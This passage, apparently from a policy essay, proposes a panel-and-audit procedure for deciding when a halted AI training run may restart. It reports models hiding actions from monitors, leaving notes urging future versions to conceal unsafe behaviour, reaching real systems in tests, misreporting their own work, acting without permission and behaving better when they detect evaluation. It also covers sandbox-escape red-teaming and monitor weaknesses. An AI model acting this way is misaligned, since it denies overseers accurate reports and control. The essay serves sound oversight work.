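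Each item in the evidence file also needs a label showing who has checked it. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms of Apollo's pilot, under which Apollo may publish what it learns from OpenAI's staff only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may say so. The evidence file could similarly label each item as independently established, attested by the developer, or unconfirmed.

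These labels could change the panel's answers. One weakness that METR and Redwood Research found at OpenAI would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times. A panellist who fully trusted OpenAI's unverified fixes might give a much lower probability of failure than one who wanted them tested.

The evidence an auditor receives can also be incomplete. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident but spent six. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on their last visit, after pointing out gaps. An auditor should compare the evidence file with the company's own index of records, and someone senior at the company should sign a statement that it has withheld nothing relevant.

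Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, suggests that a developer could disclose a run's expected dates, computing power, data and predicted capability before it starts. An auditor could also check whether these roughly fit together, because researchers know how capability tends to grow with computing power and data. If the developer predicts a modest model from an enormous computing budget, the auditor should ask why. Belfield would let companies share some details only with trusted bodies such as their home governments. A company might publicly state that its security is adequate but tell only the government which security standard it meets.

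### Target questions for a 60-day run

The main target question could be whether, during the 60 days, any process the model controls will exchange data with a system outside the approved list or switch off a monitor. An outside adjudicator would settle borderline cases.

If a successful escape left no obvious trace, a simple count would record the run as safe. The question should therefore stay open for 90 days after the run ends while an outside team searches the transcripts. The search would still miss some failures, so the panel should also estimate the chance that nobody would notice a failure within a day. For a third question, the panel could give quantiles for the time staff would take to stop the run after a serious alert.

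None of these questions covers harm that starts after training. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol had begun during training to leave instructions advising future versions of itself to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. A model could do this without leaving its sandbox, the isolated environment in which it runs.

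A narrow question about the training run alone is acceptable as long as permission to restart training doesn't also count as permission to use the model. Feakins and colleagues would object to judging the run separately, because decisions in training affect what a model does later. But a question about every later consequence would be too vague to answer or score.

### Who sits on the panel

The people who know a network best usually work for its developer. In this procedure, three of the developer's engineers explain the evidence to six outside experts, as resource experts do in a SSHAC study. The engineers also write down their own probabilities, but these do not count towards the pooled answer.

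| Group | Probability of a serious failure | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Six outside experts | 1%, 2%, 2%, 3%, 5% and 8% | 3.5% |
| Three company engineers | 0.5%, 1% and 1.5% | 1% |
| All nine | | 2.7% |

The run would stay halted under the outsiders' average but could restart under the average of all nine experts. The engineers may be right, since they know things the outsiders don't, but a reader can't tell how much of the gap comes from that knowledge and how much from wanting to get back to work. Publishing both averages at least lets readers see the gap, and the engineers can try to persuade the outsiders with evidence.

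Better access would reduce the outsiders' disadvantage. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wanted to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own, and that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal tools.

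OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. In November 2026 it signed agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, the founder of another safety research group, as saying that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that no standards yet existed for this kind of work and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

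Staff also have to feel free to volunteer bad news. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for violating its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whichever account is right, an engineer who has heard about this may hesitate to tell a panel about a flaw. Staff need a confidential way to reach the panel without asking their manager.

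### The dispute over choosing evaluators

Anthropic and OpenAI have so far chosen their own evaluators. Anthropic's first was the consultancy Accenture, which it pays directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group. That relationship conflicts with AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter whose signatories want evaluators to have no other significant business with the company and no payment that depends on their findings.

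The companies also bargained over publication. Reuters reports, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both were still seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' reports on 5 October. Anthropic disputed that this described all its discussions, and OpenAI said it did not want to approve the full text of reports. Ten days later, Anthropic announced that it could require redactions to METR's reports only in narrow categories and could not veto them. METR may also say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers still need the company's approval to publish.

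A company can influence a report even without a veto or a request for changes, because an evaluator who hopes to be invited back has a reason to be tactful. METR and Redwood stood by their findings on the Hugging Face incident, but they conceded that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after future incidents had shaped some of their judgment calls in drafting and redacting the report.

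The developer should not choose the restart panel's members, pay them or decide whether they serve again. The regulator could assemble a pool of 30 qualified people before any halt, then draw six by lot, with places reserved for experts in network security, monitoring and model behaviour. A levy on all developers could pay for the panel. The developer could object to a member for a stated reason, such as a job at a rival. Members would agree not to work for the developer for a year after serving.

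The United States has no such regulator. The White House accord of September 2026 committed companies to outside evaluation without specifying how it should work. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027, which could draw up the pool. Gabriela Ramos, a former senior UNESCO official, asks how companies select embedded evaluators and argues that an industry-controlled body would have too much say over its own oversight. Her objection is fair, but a company would find it harder to influence a pool agreed with its rivals than a contractor it chose itself.

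### Three sources of calibration questions

Good calibration questions for this panel would concern escapes, monitors or the behaviour of models in training, and the correct answers would have to be known within days, but few questions meet both conditions.

Some questions could come from results that evaluators have not yet published. For example, SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found three cases in which models had reached real systems. Before Anthropic disclosed this, an analyst could have asked experts how many cases the review would find. Quantile estimates don't work well for counts as small as three, so the number of attempted connections, which is presumably higher, might make a better question.

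Many unpublished results are scores on standard tests, which are further from the target question. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is "very difficult" to ensure such results are informative outside the test setting (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). An expert who predicts test scores well could therefore still be poor at predicting escapes.

A forthcoming red-team exercise would be closer to the target. OpenAI says it continuously has teams of its strongest models try to reach the live internet, break through security boundaries or contact agents they should be isolated from. The panel could predict how many hours the first team will need to get past the sandbox, how many separate weaknesses all the teams will find, or what share of staged incidents the monitors will catch. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal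 safety evaluations* reports that OpenAI already tests its monitors on recorded and simulated incidents, including attempts to disable them.

These are predictions in the same field as the target question, which Hanea and Nane rank as the best type. But the developer runs the exercise and can affect the answers. A team with 100 hours will usually find more flaws than a team with 10, so the question has to specify the hours, the models and the tools. The answers may also be related, as in Calleo's terrorism example, because a single misconfigured service could open several routes out.

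Forecasting next month's incident count looks simpler, but the panel would have to do it before a halt, because one as broad as OpenAI's in September may leave no incidents to count. Otherwise, the panel would have to use old logs. For example, OpenAI has been reviewing its models' past activity since July, so the panel could forecast how many unauthorised actions the review will find in the May logs, a question whose answer already exists but which nobody knows yet.

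The count also depends on the definition and on how hard people look. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general, who is suing OpenAI, cited 80 incidents showing a loss of control. OpenAI had by then informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity. These figures count different things and need not conflict, but either could answer a calibration question that asked only about "incidents". Two of the organisations that Anthropic reached after its own review had not detected the intrusions. An expert could score well on questions about such counts by knowing how thorough the monitoring is, without knowing much about the models.

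A test might use 20 questions, with ten from red-teaming and the rest split between old logs and unpublished results. An outsider should hold any answers that already exist and publish a hash of them before the panel responds.

### Whether the scores carry over to rare failures

A panel could do well on all 20 questions and still misjudge the target, because serious failures are rare and the questions cover fairly common events. Suppose one expert gives each run a 1% chance of a serious failure and another gives it 5%. A run without a serious failure favours the first expert only slightly, because the first gave that outcome a 99% probability and the second gave it 95%. The evidence would favour the first expert by 20 to 1 only after 73 such runs in a row, which would take about 18 years at four runs a year.

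Splitting the failure into steps gets round part of this problem. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at an unapproved connection during the run, one in 200 gets past the sandbox, and one in 20 of those also gets past the outer network. The expected number of escapes is

100 × 0.005 × 0.05 = 0.025,

which gives a probability of about 2.5%. Logs and red-team exercises can supply calibration questions about each step. But the calculation covers only this route. If a more capable model persuades an employee to open the connection, an expert's skill at estimating the other steps hardly matters.

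Newer models can also behave worse than experts expect. An expert who assumed each version would behave a little better than the last would have been wrong about GPT-6.1 Astra. Mowshowitz quotes the Wall Street Journal's report that it did worse than its predecessor in alignment tests. It was less honest about what it had done, and it pressed ahead with tasks without asking permission.

Researchers could test directly whether skill carries over by asking the same experts equivalent questions about successive models and comparing how the experts rank each time. Six experts are too few for this, because their two rankings would need a correlation of nearly 0.9 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. If all 30 members of the pool took part, a correlation of about 0.36 would be enough. This is another reason to score the whole pool regularly instead of testing six people during a halt.

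Nobody has measured how quickly the scores become outdated, but it could take only weeks. OpenAI cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra less than a month after GPT-6 Astra came out. Under a cautious rule, scores would expire after six months, or sooner if the developer proposes to train a model well beyond those covered by the questions.

Until somebody has tested this, the scores are too weak to determine the weights on their own. The panel could weight its experts equally and calculate the performance-weighted answer as a check. If the two answers fall on different sides of the limit, the run stays halted.

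### From private answers to an expiry date

The six experts follow the IDEA protocol and discuss the evidence in two groups, as in the malware pilot. They give written reasons for their answers, and the analyst averages their final answers.

In the example, the average is 3.5%, so the developer may not restart. The member who answered 8% wrote that the network filter and the monitor share one administrator account, and that a model that took over that account would defeat both. The developer separates the accounts, and an outside team tests the change. The rules allow a new round only after a specific improvement such as this one. The panel answers again with 1%, 1%, 2%, 2%, 3% and 4%, which average 2.2%, so the run may restart.

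The written reason gave the developer something to fix. But the members also knew their first average and the limit, and some may have lowered their estimates because they wanted to finish. Peer reviewers should check whether each member's reasons account for the change. The member who went from 8% to 4% can point to the separated accounts, but anyone whose first estimate didn't depend on the accounts would need another reason for halving it.

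The reviewers see the whole evidence file, as does the auditor. Some of it has to stay out of the published record.

| Step | What an auditor could check | What the public record would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence file | Completeness, dates and the label on each item | Network plans, customer data, model architecture |
| Target questions | Wording, date and fit with the decision rule | Names of systems on the approved list |
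| Panel selection | The pool, the draw and declared conflicts | Members' personal finances |
| Calibration questions | Date of the sealed answers, and the scores | Questions that would reveal unpatched flaws |
| Elicitation | Both rounds of answers, the reasons and the arithmetic | Which member gave which answer |
| Peer review | Objections and the replies to them | Details of unpatched flaws |
| Expiry | Whether any trigger has occurred | Raw logs |

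Redacting confidential passages can hide important evidence. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI allows it to explain how redactions affect its conclusions. The peer reviewers could go further and state whether they think the redacted passages would make a reader doubt the result.

The determination expires after 60 days. It should lapse earlier if a serious incident occurs, if the developer removes a safeguard, or if the model becomes much more capable than predicted in the file. The last trigger requires a measure of capability. According to InfoCom, a Greek technology site, OpenAI has proposed setting capability limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The company's chief scientist acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies and do not reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify the published values,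 because they come from the company's internal code. Perplexity might still work as a trigger within one company if the auditor can run the measurement.

The determination should also lapse if important evidence turns out to be wrong. Evaluators sometimes discover months later that they set up a test incorrectly. SC Media's commentary argues that they should then be able to tell each customer whether its results came from the faulty set-up. A restart panel needs the same information, so it must record the version and settings of every test it relies on.

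### Experts who want a particular result

An expert who wants the restart can write 1% while believing 5%, and one who opposes it can do the reverse. On a six-member panel with a 3% limit, a single member can block the restart by answering 18% or more.

Paying experts for accuracy does little to discourage dishonest forecasts when the event is rare. Suppose the organiser reduces an expert's fee by $10,000 for each whole point of Brier score. An expert who believes the probability is 5% but writes 1% would lose an extra 0.04² × $10,000, or $16, on average. A rule based on the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome penalises confident mistakes more heavily, but at the same rate the average loss is still only about $410. Neither amount would deter someone who owns shares in the company or strongly believes it must stop.

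Estimates collected before a halt may make later answers easier to check. If every expert in the pool estimates the risk of the current training run each quarter, a member who has answered 4% for a year and then writes 0.5% will have to explain the change. The regulator could also keep the risk limit secret and publish only its hash until the answers are in, so that nobody can aim just below it. The limit would have to change between determinations for this to work more than once.

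If the reviewers find no support for an extreme answer, they should leave it in the average and publish the result with and without it. An expert who keeps submitting unsupported answers could lose their place in the pool at the next renewal, but not during a determination.

### Errors that everyone shares

Honest experts on a panel may all rely on the same faulty evidence. SC Media reports that in the summer of 2026, models from more than one company reached real systems during security tests. The testing firm Irregular traced the incidents its customers disclosed to the same problem in one test scenario. A panel that treated the companies' results as independent confirmation would have counted one mistake several times.

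Adding more experts does little about a shared error. If the errors of any two experts have a correlation of ρ, the average of n experts is about as reliable as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, six experts are equivalent to 1.7 independent experts, and 100 experts are equivalent to just under two. The organiser would gain more from a second test built by a different firm than from doubling the panel. The evidence file should also show which results share software or a test environment.

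A model that recognises tests can produce misleading results even when each test works as intended. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes joint research with OpenAI, which found that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects how they behave. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, more tests of the same kind may make the panel more confident without making its judgements more accurate.

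The panel can at least separate the part of its estimate that depends on this. Suppose the members put the chance of failure at 2% if the tests reflect the model's normal behaviour and at 20% if they do not, and think there is a 15% chance that they do not. The overall probability is

0.85 × 2% + 0.15 × 20% = 4.7%.

Almost two-thirds of the estimated risk comes from the chance that the tests are misleading. Another clean test would do little to reduce that part of the risk, but evidence from sources other than tests might. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Evaluators with access to earlier versions and records of ordinary internal use could look for behaviour the model hid in tests.

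That reply is incomplete because a sufficiently capable model might suspect that someone is watching during ordinary work too, and researchers can't yet reliably read its intentions from its internal calculations. The 15% is also a guess, and the experts have very little past experience to base it on. A regulator that finds this guess too uncertain can require a lower limit or keep the run halted until evaluators find better evidence.

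### Auditing the procedure and verifying the answer

Like the NRC's figure of one in five billion, a figure such as 2.2% can look more trustworthy than it is, especially after an audit. Estimates of AI risk have a weaker scientific basis than estimates of reactor risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a notable lack of stable scientific consensus and attributes it to rapid change.

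When a company writes only that "we concluded" a system was ready, the uncertainty usually remains, but readers have no estimate to question. The record can discourage false confidence by listing the six experts' answers next to their average and rounding that average to "about 2%". It should also state that even a training run without incident would provide almost no evidence that the estimate was right.

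An auditor can certify that the regulator drew six qualified people by lot, that they all had the same file, and that the average was calculated correctly from their answers. A technical evaluator can also test some of the evidence by attacking the patched service or checking that the accounts are separate. Neither can certify that the risk is 2.2%, because even a perfectly run elicitation might miss a danger that nobody has thought of. It is also possible to reach a sensible estimate by luck when the elicitation is badly run.

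An auditor can defend the claim that the panel followed the registered procedure, but not the claim that the run is safe. The audit opinion should state this distinction, and a company that quotes the audit as if it meant the run is safe should have to publish a correction.

### Landemore's citizens' assembly

Even a correct audit helps little if a rival company or government doesn't trust the people behind it. In the essay *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), the political scientist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, argue that evaluators who are engaged by the labs and use the labs' own risk thresholds cannot reassure a rival. They propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments.

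Landemore and Tang compare the AI race to a stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only if all of them cooperate, but any of them can leave to catch a hare alone. Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 10 to a company, racing ahead is worth 4 whatever its rival does, and slowing down alone is worth nothing. The company should slow down only if it thinks its rival is more than 40% likely to do the same. Their remedy is assurance, which requires verification and a witness that every side finds credible.

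An auditable determination could provide some of the verification. If Company A can see that Company B's restarts depend on a limit and a panel that B doesn't control, A has more reason to expect B to keep to the slowdown. This wouldn't help if A prefers a lead to a shared slowdown, because the race would no longer be a stag hunt.

The assembly is better suited to setting the limit than to estimating the risk. Its members could decide whether people should tolerate a training run with a 3% chance of a serious containment failure, and how many such runs to allow in a year. They would need a technical panel to tell them whether the chance was 2% or 20%. The assembly would probably take too long to convene during a two-week halt, so it would have to set the limit in advance. Governments and companies would still have to agree to follow the limit.
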